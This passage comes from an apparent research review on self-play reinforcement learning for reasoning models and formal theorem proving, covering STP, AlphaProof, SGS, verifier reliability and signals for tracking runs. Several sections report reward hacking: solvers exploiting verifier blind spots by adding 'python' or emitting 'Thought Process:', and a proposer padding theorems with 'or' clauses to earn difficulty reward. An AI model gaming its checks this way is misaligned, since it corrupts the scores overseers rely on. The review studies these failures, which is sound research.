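| AIME 2025 | 7.4 | 9.9 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

Selective training kept most of the gain in reliability without narrowing the range of problems the model could solve. But it hardly widened that range except on the AIME, where a ten-point gain is only three problems. The change in the total number of problems solved also understates what the model learned, because problems it can no longer solve can offset newly solved ones.

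Cai and colleagues achieved a larger increase with help from a teacher. In each of three rounds, they chose 20 problems at or just beyond the model's limit, trained it on the teacher's worked solutions, and then used ordinary reinforcement learning. This raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points. A few examples can evidently help a model solve problems it would not solve by itself, but a model in a closed loop would have to find those examples without a teacher.

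#### How sharpening can become new ability

The two sides are closer when solutions have many steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) starts from the fact that the chance of completing a chain of reasoning shrinks exponentially with its length. Suppose a model gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, and one wrong step ruins the solution. It will complete a 100-step solution about once in 38,000 attempts, so all 256 attempts in a pass@256 test will almost always fail. If practice on shorter problems raises its accuracy to 99 per cent on these steps, each of which it could already do, it will complete the whole solution more than one time in three.

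A base model gives some probability to almost any text, including every short proof, so it "already contains" its later solutions only in a weak sense. Sharpening can make the model much more likely to find a proof in a practical number of attempts, which matters more. But it cannot supply a step that the model almost never takes. The models in *Select and Improve* lacked such a step when they had learned only one method.

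*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, calls the dispute unresolved but describes a partial consensus that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens existing abilities where the base model already succeeds, and may produce new ones near the edge of what the model can do. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) says that models may learn to combine skills from pretraining, but that it is unclear how far they can learn completely new ones.

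Self-play could have an advantage over training on a fixed dataset, because a proposer can write the intermediate problems that the dataset lacks. R-Zero's reward favours problems that already count as solved at pass@256, so it can widen the range of problems the solver can solve only indirectly, if the solver later combines steps it has practised. In Wang, Li and colleagues' 15-round run, where the only check was a majority vote, the range soon narrowed. Pass@8 rose from 73.8 in round two to 75.4 in round four, then fell to 55.6 by round 15. The average number of different correct solutions per problem dropped from 2.6 to 1.4 after the peak.

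## The longest runs, in formal mathematics

A proof checker stays reliable as questions get harder, unlike a majority vote. In Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, a theorem and its proof are both code. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms or from earlier results. It rejects a proof with a gap, however convincing it looks, so a solver trained against Lean can't earn reward for a wrong proof.

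Problems are also easy to produce, because nobody has to supply an answer. Any well-formed statement will do, and even a false one is useful if the system can prove it false. But the kernel can't check whether a statement is worth proving or means what its author intended. Suppose someone translates "every number above 1 is smaller than its square" into Lean and leaves out "above 1". The new statement is false, since ½ is larger than ¼, and a solver could waste thousands of attempts trying to prove it.

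### STP

Even with a perfect checker, a model trained on a fixed list of theorems eventually finds too few new proofs to learn much from. In *STP*, Dong and Ma (2025) examined a model that had proved about 11 per cent of its list. It made 2.5 million attempts at the theorems it had not yet proved, and 131 succeeded, or about one in 19,000. Training on so few new proofs had almost no effect.

Their Self-play Theorem Prover adds a proposer, which takes a theorem the solver has already proved and writes a related statement. For example, given 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for x between 0 and 1, it proposed 1 + xⁿ ≤ (1 + x)²ⁿ for every positive whole number n. The solver makes 32 attempts at each new statement. The proposer then trains on the statements that the solver proved in at most a quarter of its attempts, except long statements with short proofs. To keep the topics varied, the training program gives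 more weight to statements that resemble the unproved theorems on the original list.

Over 48 rounds in Lean, STP made 241 million attempts and proved 28.5 per cent of a list of about 89,000 statements. The previous best was 13.2 per cent, from a different model trained without a proposer. STP also improved faster than training without a proposer when both started from the same model. When the solver had proved 11 per cent of the list, it could prove at least 47 per cent of the proposer's statements, so it had far more to learn from.

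STP's skill carried over to theorems outside the training list. On a test of high-school competition problems, it proved 65.0 per cent within 3,200 attempts. DeepSeek's own reinforcement-learning version of the same starting model proved 54.9 per cent. Part of STP's lead came from the statements it had generated itself, since including them in a final round of training added 2 to 3 points on held-out tests.

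Dong and Ma also checked 20 of the statements that STP had failed to prove and found that only 7 were provable. Many of the others lacked a necessary assumption. They estimate that a perfect prover would score between 38.7 and 68.5 per cent on the list. If the curve flattens in that range, the system may have run out of provable statements rather than stopped learning.

### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, is closer to AlphaZero. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that suggests the next step of a proof and estimates how many steps remain. A tree search uses both outputs to explore possible proofs. The search works better here than in ordinary text because Lean shows exactly what remains to be proved after every step.

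Most of AlphaProof's training was not self-play, because people had written the problems. A version of Google's Gemini model translated about a million of them into 80 million Lean statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement, so it could learn even from a bad translation.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof trains again on variants of the target. Gemini writes simpler versions, generalisations and possible intermediate results, and further rounds build on the most promising ones. This produces hundreds of thousands of variants for each target. A copy of AlphaProof then trains on them while still attempting the original problem. Gemini, the proposer, does not learn during this process.

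The table shows the share of held-out competition problems that AlphaProof solved. Compute is the average per problem, measured in time on one of Google's specialised processors.

| Compute per problem | International Mathematical Olympiad | Putnam (undergraduate) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes of search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 hours of search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 days of training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
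| 500 days of training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

With training on variants, AlphaProof solved about 15 per cent more of the problems than with search alone, but the last tenfold increase in compute added only 4 points on one test and 11 on the other. As in Hex, steady gains required multiplying the compute. At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved. Each of the three took two to three days of training on variants. These results show that training on self-made variants of a problem helps the system solve that problem, but not that it helps with unrelated ones.

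### Self-guided self-play

Bailey, Wen and their co-authors set out to see how far self-play could go on a fixed list of hard problems. Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), adds a guide that judges the proposer's work. All three roles began as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters that DeepSeek had already trained to write Lean proofs. Each round works as follows:

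1. The solver makes eight attempts at each of 3,323 target theorems.
2. For every target that the solver has never proved, the proposer writes a related theorem that should be easier.
3. The solver makes eight attempts at each of these new theorems, and Lean checks all the proofs.
4. The guide scores each new theorem for relevance to its target and for clarity.
5. The solver trains on its correct proofs, leaving out theorems that it proved in more than half of its attempts. The proposer trains on a reward that combines difficulty with the guide's score.

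The reward is a product, R = D × G. As in Absolute Zero, the difficulty D is 1 − s for a success rate of s, and 0 if every attempt failed. Here it is also 0 if s was among the highest 30 per cent in the round. The guide's score is

G = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy),

where relevance runs from 0 to 5, complexity from 0 to 4, and redundancy is 1 if the theorem has unnecessary assumptions and 0 otherwise. G can't fall below 0, and it is 0 whenever complexity is 3 or 4.

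If the solver proves a new theorem in two of eight attempts, and the guide gives it 4 for relevance, 1 for complexity and 0 for redundancy, then D is 0.75, G is 6 and the reward is 4.5. A theorem that the solver proves only once has a higher D, 0.875, but if its conclusion is a jumble of unrelated claims, both G and the reward are 0.

SGS ran for 200 rounds, about four times as many as STP, but it generated just over 6 billion tokens (word fragments), while STP generated 51.3 billion. STP had a much longer list of theorems, though, and both systems made roughly 2,500 attempts per listed theorem, counting attempts at self-made problems.

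#### What the run achieved

In fewer than 80 rounds, SGS passed the level at which the best reinforcement-learning baseline, trained on the same targets without a proposer, was expected to level off. Curves fitted to each run gave SGS an estimated ceiling 7 per cent higher than the baseline's. The solver's pass@8 on the targets also rose steadily, so it was not losing old skills as it gained new ones.

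SGS proved almost 10 per cent of the 1,346 targets that the baseline never proved. This comparison somewhat favours SGS, which had made 8 million attempts by then, compared with the baseline's 4 million. The baseline's score on this group is also zero by definition, and a second baseline run would probably prove some of the theorems by luck. Still, SGS made steady progress on them from the start, which is hard to explain by luck alone.

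The 7-billion-parameter model also proved more of the target theorems than a related model with 671 billion parameters. The larger model had only four attempts at each theorem, while the smaller one had over a thousand and trained as it went. The result shows how much a small model can gain from practising on a known list of theorems, but it doesn't show that the small model became better at mathematics than the larger one.

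Bailey and colleagues then changed one part of the system at a time, except that the version without targets also had no guide.

| Version | What happened to the self-made theorems | Result on the targets |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | Stayed similar to the targets in length and form | Fitted ceiling of 67.1% |
| No guide | Over 80% became strings of "or" clauses | Fitted ceiling of 65.5% |
| Proposer not trained | Soon became too easy | Worse than without the guide, better than the baseline |
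| Proposer not shown the targets | Hard, but unrelated to the targets | No better than the baseline |
| Different training rule for the solver | The proposer had almost no reward to learn from | No better than using that rule without self-play |

A statement with a string of "or" clauses can be hard to prove without being instructive. To prove "A or B or C", the solver has to prove only one part, but it first has to find the part that is true. Without the guide, the proposer learned to write such statements, which earned a high difficulty reward, and their conclusions grew to nearly ten times the length of those in the targets. The solver had more usable problems than in the full system but proved fewer targets. With the guide, the share of "or" statements stayed near the targets' level of under 10 per cent, partly because the guide's instructions specifically penalise them.

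The targets seem to have mattered more than the guide. Removing the guide lowered the fitted ceiling by only 1.6 points, not much more than the uncertainty in the fit, while removing the targets as well eliminated the whole gain. The guide may matter more in longer runs, because the worst degeneration began only after about 4 million attempts. A proposer that never sees the targets might also teach skills that this score doesn't measure. But the experiment gives little support to the idea that a model can decide for itself what to practise and still improve at what people want.

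In the last row of the table, a training rule similar to GRPO caused entropy collapse. The rule used in the main run kept the solver's attempts varied.

Bailey and colleagues also looked at the last 300 targets the solver proved. As the solver came closer to proving a target, it trained on more of the theorems written for that target. This would be expected if those theorems were useful stepping stones, but also if the solver were simply improving at everything.

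### The fitted curve and its ceiling

The estimate of 67.1 per cent comes from an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / [1 + (Cₘ/C)ᴮ].

Here C is compute, measured in attempts, and R is the share of targets proved by that point. R₀ is the share at the start, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. Cₘ is the compute at which the run has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, the run has made three quarters of its possible gain at three times Cₘ and nine tenths at nine times Cₘ. The curve is S-shaped when compute is on a logarithmic axis. On a linear axis, a curve with B = 1 rises more and more slowly from the start.

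The formula comes from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), who used more than 400,000 hours of processor time to study ordinary reinforcement learning. They kept the model and the training problems fixed and measured accuracy on 1,000 held-out problems from the same source. In their largest test, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of a run and extended it to 100,000, and the results followed the prediction closely.

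The ceiling depends on the training method. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent. Larger models also had higher ceilings. Other changes, such as the order of the problems, mainly affected how quickly a run approached its ceiling. Khatri and colleagues also found that a method that did better at low compute could fall behind as compute increased.

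These results make the curve a reasonable tool for SGS, although the original formula assumes fixed training data, while SGS keeps adding new problems and its score counts successes on the training targets. The formula also assumes a ceiling, A. Fitting it to a run that would never level off would still produce a value for A, so the fit can't show that a ceiling exists.

The estimated ceiling for SGS was fairly stable. Fits to random halves of the data gave ceilings with a standard deviation of 1.1 per cent. Leaving out the last 30 per cent of the run lowered the estimate by 1.6 per cent, so a longer run might raise it. Bailey and colleagues treat the fit as a supplement to long runs, not a substitute for them.

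The run may show sustained gains, or it may not have gone on long enough to saturate. It was still improving after 200 rounds, while most of the longer runs outside formal mathematics had stopped improving within ten. But it was also still below its predicted ceiling. The baseline proved 1,977 targets, and SGS added fewer than 135 that the baseline never proved, so SGS proved at most about 63.5 per cent of the targets.

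On the other reading, the run was saturating slowly. Its curve implies that even unlimited compute would leave about 1,100 of the 3,323 targets unproved. Some of these may be unprovable, as many of STP's leftover statements were, though the SGS team had tried to remove false ones. The ceiling also applies only to this setup, which used one small model and a guide that stayed fixed. Bailey and colleagues expect that a fixed guide won't be enough for the hardest problems, because what makes a stepping stone useful will change as the solver improves.

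#### Help from outside

SGS relied on much human work and several other models. People wrote most of the target problems, and other models translated them into Lean. The researchers removed easy and false statements with two other theorem provers, then removed more false ones with GPT-5 mini. They trained the guide on 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini to give its scores in a readable format. They also wrote its instructions by trial and error, reading the theorems from a long test run and adding penalties for the faults they noticed.

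All of this was one-off help, given before the main run. The hand-written penalties are its weakest part because they cover only faults people had already seen, and a longer run or a stronger proposer might reveal others.

SGS also has no held-out score. STP and AlphaProof both improved on theorems outside their training lists, so SGS probably would too, but the size of that gain is unknown.

### The AI proofs of 2026

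Hubert and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that AlphaProof worked mainly on competition problems, which use a fixed library of known concepts. They thought research mathematics would also require building new theory. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. The proof, which he found with Anthropic's Claude, is 17 million lines of Lean.

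The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independently written checkers accepted it. Because the kernel alone can't detect a proof of the wrong statement, two tools also confirmed that the theorem is exactly the hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's main library. Experts had already vetted that statement.

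Checking the proof was much faster than understanding it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, separately checked all 175,187 files and found no errors. Rubinstein is also writing an account for human readers, with help from AI models. The second draft, dated 22 November, was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove. This is strong evidence for the forecast's premise about checking, at least in mathematics, because the proof had been checked before anyone had fully explained it.

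The proof is much weaker evidence about self-play, because people chose the problem and little is public about how the model learned to solve it. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), Alpöge released a four-page note and the code, but no paper. Anthropic's account of an earlier result on the same subject describes how Claude wrote up its findings, how two mathematicians examined them and how Claude helped formalize the result in Lean, but it doesn't explain how the company trained the model.

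OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, raises the same difficulty. The company used 10,000 copies of an unreleased model, which generated 130 billion tokens in 88 hours, according to *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), an interview with one of its researchers. That is about 2.5 times as many tokens as STP's whole training run and 20 times as many as SGS's. Brown describes running copies in parallel as a way to give a model more thinking time. Some of the success therefore came from compute spent on the problem itself, as with AlphaProof's search, and the token total does not measure the training that came before.

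The training data is also part of a dispute over credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem with Alpöge and put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Smithsonian Magazine reports that, according to Buckmaster, OpenAI employees said the model did not look up user data but did not answer whether it had trained on those sessions. Scientific American reports the same allegation. OpenAI denies seeing the unpublished work and says that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model.

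Neither company appears to have said publicly how much self-play, if any, went into training these models. The models could have learned from self-made theorems on a scale far beyond STP and SGS, or mainly from human-written problems and proofs. Their proofs could have come from either kind of training, so we can't tell from them whether the ceiling fitted to SGS would also apply to a much larger system.

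## What would have to hold for open-ended gains

The curve fitted to SGS can't show whether self-play could produce gains indefinitely, because its formula assumes a ceiling. Another approach is to define an open-ended system and work out what would sustain it.

### Novel and learnable

In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) call a system open-ended if an observer finds its output both novel and learnable. The output is a sequence of items, such as proofs, programs or successive versions of a player, and the observer tries to predict later items from earlier ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items.

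- Novelty: for any t and any later item T, some item T′ after T has ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T). However much the observer has seen, something harder to predict is still to come.
- Learnability: ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T. Seeing more of the sequence always makes the later items easier to predict.

A television showing random noise fails the test of novelty. The observer soon learns how often each shade appears, and after that every picture is equally hard to predict. If the television keeps switching to arbitrary new kinds of noise, the output stays novel but is no longer learnable, because past channels don't help the observer predict the next. The self-play program that cycles through rock, paper and scissors also fails on novelty, since an observer who has recognised the cycle can predict every later version.

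Hughes and his co-authors count AlphaGo as open-ended, at least for a while, but narrow. Its moves surprised professionals, and people who studied its play got better results against it, yet it kept finding strategies that beat them. They also allow a system to be open-ended for a limited time, as with AdA, an agent that practised in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible tasks. AdA began to gain fewer new abilities after about a month, because both the tasks and its network were too limited.

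The definition depends on the observer. If people could no longer understand a system's discoveries, it would stop being open-ended to them even if it was still improving. Novel output doesn't guarantee greater ability, since a proposer could keep inventing surprising puzzles that teach nothing useful. For the forecast to hold, scores must keep rising on an outside test, which is a stronger requirement.

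### Five conditions for sustained gains

The forecast's premises become stricter when they have to hold indefinitely, because the solver's own progress can undermine them.

| | Condition | What would violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Check | The verifier keeps rewarding right answers more than any wrong answers the solver learns to produce. | The solver discovers a type of wrong answer that the verifier reliably accepts. |
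| Problems | Every round includes problems that the solver can sometimes solve and that teach it something new. | The proposer rewords old exercises or writes problems that are hard but not instructive. |
| Room to learn | The learner has enough parameters and computing time to absorb new skills without losing old ones. | Good new problems stop helping until developers enlarge the network. |
| Outside information | The system obtains every fact that its tasks require and that it can't work out for itself. | A task depends on the result of an experiment that nobody has run. |
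| Transfer | Practice also raises scores on problems that nobody used to design or train the system. | Scores rise only on the system's own problems. |

A check that works at the start may not keep working. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors. One of these studies tested a verifier that had no answer key. The share of wrong answers it rejected fell from 68 to 17 per cent as the models writing them got stronger, presumably because their mistakes became more convincing.

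### What theory has proved and what it only proposes

Researchers disagree about whether a system needs outside information to keep improving. Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, argues that an agent in a closed system can master any capability under three conditions. Its feedback must be informative and match the real goal, its experience must be broad enough, and it must have enough capacity and computing power. Schaul imagines such a system, with a proof checker, a list of conjectures and a growing stock of intermediate results, eventually proving the Riemann hypothesis. The proof that Levent Alpöge found with Claude in 2026 doesn't test Schaul's claim, because a model working with a mathematician isn't a closed system.

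The position paper *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* lists different conditions: a proposer and verifier that improve along with the solver, a model whose capacity grows, and an active search for outside information. It argues that the information already in a closed loop limits how much the loop can improve. That limit matters less for Schaul's example, since the axioms already determine what can be proved.

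The position paper calls its three designs necessary, but its small experiments didn't test whether progress stops when one is removed. AlphaGo Zero kept improving for weeks without outside information, so not every task requires it. The evidence that roles must improve together is mixed. *SCOPE* stopped improving after one round when its proposer was frozen, which supports training the proposer, but the rules of Go and Lean's kernel never needed to improve. Growing capacity is necessary for endless gains, since a network of fixed size with fixed thinking time has only a finite number of possible behaviours. Nobody knows how soon that limit would matter in practice.

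The need for a reliable check has the best theoretical support. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses a model that repeatedly generates data, keeps what a verifier accepts and retrains on it. The analysis uses linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. The verifier has its own estimate of that relationship and accepts data points that lie close enough to it. Yi and colleagues proved that the model ends up with the verifier's estimate, wherever the model starts. A stricter verifier changes how fast this happens but not the final result.

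Suppose the true slope of a line is 2.0 and the verifier's estimate centres on 2.3. A model that starts at 3.0 improves until it reaches 2.3 and then stops, still wrong by 0.3. A model that starts at 1.5 improves until it reaches 2.0, then gets worse as it continues towards 2.3. The early gains are real in both cases, but only an unbiased verifier would lead the model to the true slope.

This proof is about filtering and retraining in a simple statistical model, so it doesn't directly cover reinforcement learning in a language model. Yi and colleagues saw similar behaviour in an image generator that they trained on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained for 40 rounds on its own output. With an outside verifier, its digits came to look like those of a generator trained on 60,000 real images, but without one they degenerated.

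A simulation in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) suggests that a verifier's blind spot can harm users more than it harms training. The verifier accepted some of a small model's wrong answers and sent the answers it rejected to a teacher for correction. Over eight rounds of retraining, the error rate users saw fell from 33 to 25 per cent and then levelled off, whereas it reached zero with a perfect verifier. But the small model's own error rate was only about 2 percentage points higher than with a perfect verifier under the same training rule.

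The theory of computation sets a more general limit. The survey by Chen, Wang and Qu describes a proof that, under certain assumptions, no finite series of internal revisions lets a system solve a fundamentally harder class of problems than before. Solving those problems would require an outside source of answers. A system could still become far better at problems it can already solve in principle, as AlphaGo Zero did.

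### When the number of proved theorems grows exponentially

For an idealised form of self-play, there is also a proof of endless growth. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, treat theorems as points in a network. Two theorems are neighbours if every prover of a given type would do about equally well on both. In each round, the conjecturer (their term for the proposer) starts from theorems that the system has already proved and moves at random to neighbouring ones. The prover attempts these, a proof checker confirms its successes, and the prover trains on them. The result rests on five assumptions:

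1. The system starts with a supply of theorems whose proofs it knows.
2. After training on proved theorems, the prover succeeds with probability at least p on all but a small share ε of theorems drawn from the same source.
3. Its success rates on neighbouring theorems differ by at most p/2.
4. The conjecturer can list the neighbours of any theorem.
5. The network is infinite and well connected. For any finite set of theorems, at least a share 1/κ of the connections from its members lead outside the set.

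The fifth assumption holds in an endlessly branching tree where every theorem has three neighbours. However large a set of theorems is, more than a third of its connections lead outside it, so κ is 3. The assumption fails if the theorems form a line, because a block of 1,000 consecutive theorems has 2,000 connections and only the two at its ends lead outside.

If ε is below 1/(2κ²), Chen and Li prove that, with high probability, the number of theorems the prover can prove after t rounds is at least a constant times

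[(1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²))]²ᵗ.

For the branching tree with ε at 1 per cent, this lower bound grows by about 10 per cent a round, or roughly 12,000-fold in 100 rounds. If ε is above 5.6 per cent, the proof no longer guarantees growth. Weaker connections lower this limit, to 0.5 per cent when κ is 10.

The theorem assumes much of what has proved difficult in self-play experiments. The prover has to train equally well in every round, however far the theorems have moved from the starting set, so it must always have room to learn. The third assumption requires a path from easy theorems to hard ones without large jumps. A real conjecturer is a language model, which has no list of neighbouring theorems to choose from at random and may keep producing the same few kinds of statement. The theorem shows that a closed loop can expand without limit under these conditions, but not that mathematics or language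 models satisfy them.

A prover can prove more theorems without proving harder or more valuable ones. Once it has learned to add, it can prove endless statements such as 2 + 3 = 5. Chen and Li acknowledge that the number of proved theorems may rise through ever more complicated arithmetic. That number could therefore grow exponentially while the prover's results plateau on a fixed list of important theorems, such as the one used to test SGS. Without its guide, the SGS proposer could have kept inventing new statements by adding more "or" clauses.

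Chen and Li suggest also counting the theorems that lie within a few steps of one the prover can prove. Suppose two provers can each prove six theorems. If the first prover's theorems all belong to one cluster and the second's are spread over two, the second has more theorems within reach. Chen and Li designed a conjecturer that favours this kind of variety, which should reduce repetition. But the measure doesn't capture how deep or useful a theorem is.

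### The further condition for acceleration

Models of a software intelligence explosion describe a different feedback loop, in which AI improves the software that runs and trains AI. Their key quantity is the returns parameter r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research input. In the Effective Altruism Forum post *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, r is 1 if doubling research input doubles efficiency, and 2 if it quadruples efficiency.

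Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* considers what happens when AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research. Growth then keeps accelerating if and only if r is greater than 1. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought calls this acceleration a "software singularity".

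Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, and twice as many AI researchers do twice as much work. The table shows how long each doubling takes.

| Returns r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |

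When r is 2, total research has to grow only 1.4-fold for efficiency to double again, while the AI workforce has already doubled. Each doubling therefore takes about 30 per cent less time than the one before, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite after 41 months. Real software would reach some limit before that. When r is 0.5, total research has to quadruple for each doubling, which takes a doubled workforce twice as long. Efficiency still rises by the same amount every year, which would count as a sustained gain but not as acceleration.

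The forum post argues that nobody has measured r well, because existing estimates rely on flawed data and models. The calculation also assumes that research needs no extra chips for experiments. If it does need them, twice as many AI researchers will produce less than twice the output.

Self-play with a fixed method and fixed compute does not create this loop. SGS became better at proving theorems, but it did not use that skill to improve its training rule or the software that ran it. A stronger solver might still learn more from each attempt, but a good proposer sets harder problems as the solver improves, so the share of successful attempts stays about the same. Harder problems also often need longer attempts, so the same compute allows fewer of them. To create the loop, the system would have to transfer its skill to AI research, and the returns to that research would have to exceed 1.

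### Where no reliable check exists

A reliable check is hardest to find in writing, medicine and policy. Yu and colleagues surveyed self-play research and found that it concentrates on subjects with checkable answers. They also tested nine language models as judges on 150 examples in which length, formatting or tone could mislead them. Without written marking criteria, no judge chose the better answer more than 54 per cent of the time on average, barely better than guessing. With criteria, the averages rose to between 64 and 84 per cent, which would still leave a solver plenty of errors to exploit.

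Some researchers reply that a verifier doesn't need to be perfect. Let J be the share of right answers that a verifier accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. A verifier that accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones has a J of 0.7. In the mathematical model in *Rate or Fate?* (2026), random errors slow learning but don't stop it as long as J is above 0. At 0 the solver learns nothing, and below 0 it gets worse.

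Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested the effect of verifier errors on an 8-billion-parameter model trained on short Python problems. They grouped the model's attempts by problem and reversed all the test results in randomly chosen groups. Reversing 20 per cent of the groups shrinks the average update to 60 per cent of its normal size but leaves its direction unchanged. The final score was within a point of the 89.0 reached without errors, although given the margin of error, the true loss could be almost 3 points.

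Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time, so the solver had no lasting blind spot to exploit. They also trained the model with language models as verifiers. Its best score was 87.1 with a 30-billion-parameter verifier and 70.4 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 90.0 with real tests. The model had started at 48.7, so even the weaker verifier helped, but it produced only about half the gain that real tests did.

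Gupta and Joshi conclude that the type of verifier error matters more than how often it occurs. In one experiment they describe, an arithmetic verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python". The solver learned to include the word, and its true accuracy was 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent under a correct verifier. When the trick worked only half the time, the solver didn't adopt it. In another study, a language model was the judge, and 94 per cent of the solver's outputs ended up as just the words "Thought Process:".

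Short experiments can also make a bad check look better than it is. Gupta and Joshi report that a mathematics model from Alibaba's Qwen family gained 21.4 points on a standard test after training with random rewards and 29.1 points after training with correct ones. Researchers still disagree about why random rewards helped. These gains mostly did not appear in other model families, yet 44 of the 46 training studies in the review used a Qwen model.

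A better judge can't make up for the wrong marking criteria. In a medical study in the same review, a weak judge's error rate when crediting the solver with meeting new criteria rose from 39 to 65 per cent. A strong judge did not show this trend. But when other judges compared whole answers without the criteria, they preferred the untrained model's answer on 78 per cent of prompts. The solver had learned to satisfy the criteria without giving better answers overall.

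Schaul proposes replacing one universal judge with many narrow language games, such as debates or negotiations, each with an easily defined score. Another judge would only have to decide which games help, and could do so after seeing the results. This is easier than marking every answer, but the choice of games still needs a reliable check, because a model could become better at winning debates without becoming better at finding the truth.

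*G-Zero* goes further and trains without a judge, using hints that the model writes for itself. Huang and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, at least one round of training comes close to the best achievable result. However, their definition of "best" includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, so the theorem describes progress towards a fixed target and gives no reason to expect open-ended gains.

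The most practical reply is to combine easy but imperfect checks with occasional reliable ones. Gupta and Joshi describe a system that obtained correct labels for 20 per cent of its problems. This prevented collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose at random. Errors that a model can exploit need much more frequent correction. In the arithmetic experiments, using a trusted verifier on every tenth step delayed progress that would otherwise have plateaued, but preventing collapse required the verifier on every second step. In medicine, a reliable check could mean following patients for months, so a training loop that needed such frequent checks could go no faster than the trials.

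## Signs that forecasters can track

Forecasters can judge where a long self-play run is heading before it finishes. The table lists eight measurements, roughly in order of how early they give warning. The order is partly a judgement, because most of the studies behind it tracked only a few of these measurements.

| Measurement | Favours sustained gain | Favours saturation or collapse | Who can see it |
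|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between reward and true success rate | Small and stable | Widens from round to round | The developer, or anyone who can rerun the code |
| Solver entropy on unsolved problems | Stable | Falls towards zero | Anyone, if the saved versions are public |
| Share of new problems worth training on | Steady as the solver improves | Falls towards zero | The developer, or anyone who can rerun the code |
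| Variety across rounds | New kinds of problem keep appearing | Old kinds return in new wording | Anyone, if the problems are public |
| Gain per doubling of compute on a held-out test | Grows with each doubling | Shrinks towards zero | Anyone, if the developer reports every saved version |
| Fitted ceiling | Keeps rising as data are added | Settles | Anyone who has the full curve |
| Results against old versions and a trained adversary | New versions beat all old ones, and attacks get more expensive | Old versions start winning again, or cheap attacks keep working | Anyone, if the saved versions are public |
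| Transfer to untouched subjects | Scores rise there too | Scores rise only on the practised task | Anyone who can use the finished model |

### Warnings from inside the run

The reward gap is the average reward on a sample of training problems minus the share of answers that an independent check finds correct. If the solver's attempts agree 90 per cent of the time but only 55 per cent are right, the gap is 35 points. In the leak-rate experiment by Pu and colleagues, this gap widened before test scores fell, possibly because practice on stored problems kept the model stable for a while. At the lowest leak rate the scores never fell far, so a wide gap doesn't always lead to collapse.

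A gap of zero between the reward and the measured accuracy can also mislead. If running code decides both, they will match even when the code solves the wrong problem, as it did for the model that misread "at most 7". An independent check therefore has to use another method, such as having experts mark a sample.

Nobody has established how many errors are safe. The mathematical model in *Rate or Fate?* puts the danger point at J = 0, where a verifier accepts wrong answers as often as right ones. Pu and colleagues calculate a J of 0.6 for a filter that accepted every valid program and 40 per cent of the invalid ones, yet the run using it collapsed. They argue that self-play tolerates fewer errors than training on fixed problems, because bad problems also change what the proposer writes next.

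Entropy is calculated from the probabilities the solver gives to each possible next word fragment. If p is the probability of a fragment, the entropy at that point in the answer is −Σ p log₂ p. Two equally likely fragments give 1 bit, while a 99-to-1 split gives 0.08 bits. Averaging over many answers gives one figure per round. A fall in entropy can leave the proposer with too few useful problems, as happened when entropy collapsed in one version of the theorem prover SGS.

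But entropy also falls when a solver masters its problems, so it should be measured on the problems the solver still gets wrong. Even there, entropy can stay high if the solver phrases one wrong answer in many ways, so counting the different final answers is a useful second check.

The share of problems worth training on is the fraction that are valid and that the solver gets right in some attempts but not all. If the proposer writes 1,000 problems, 600 are valid, and the solver gets 240 of those right only some of the time, the share is 24 per cent. A rising share isn't always a good sign, as SGS without its guide and R-Zero's flawed questions showed.

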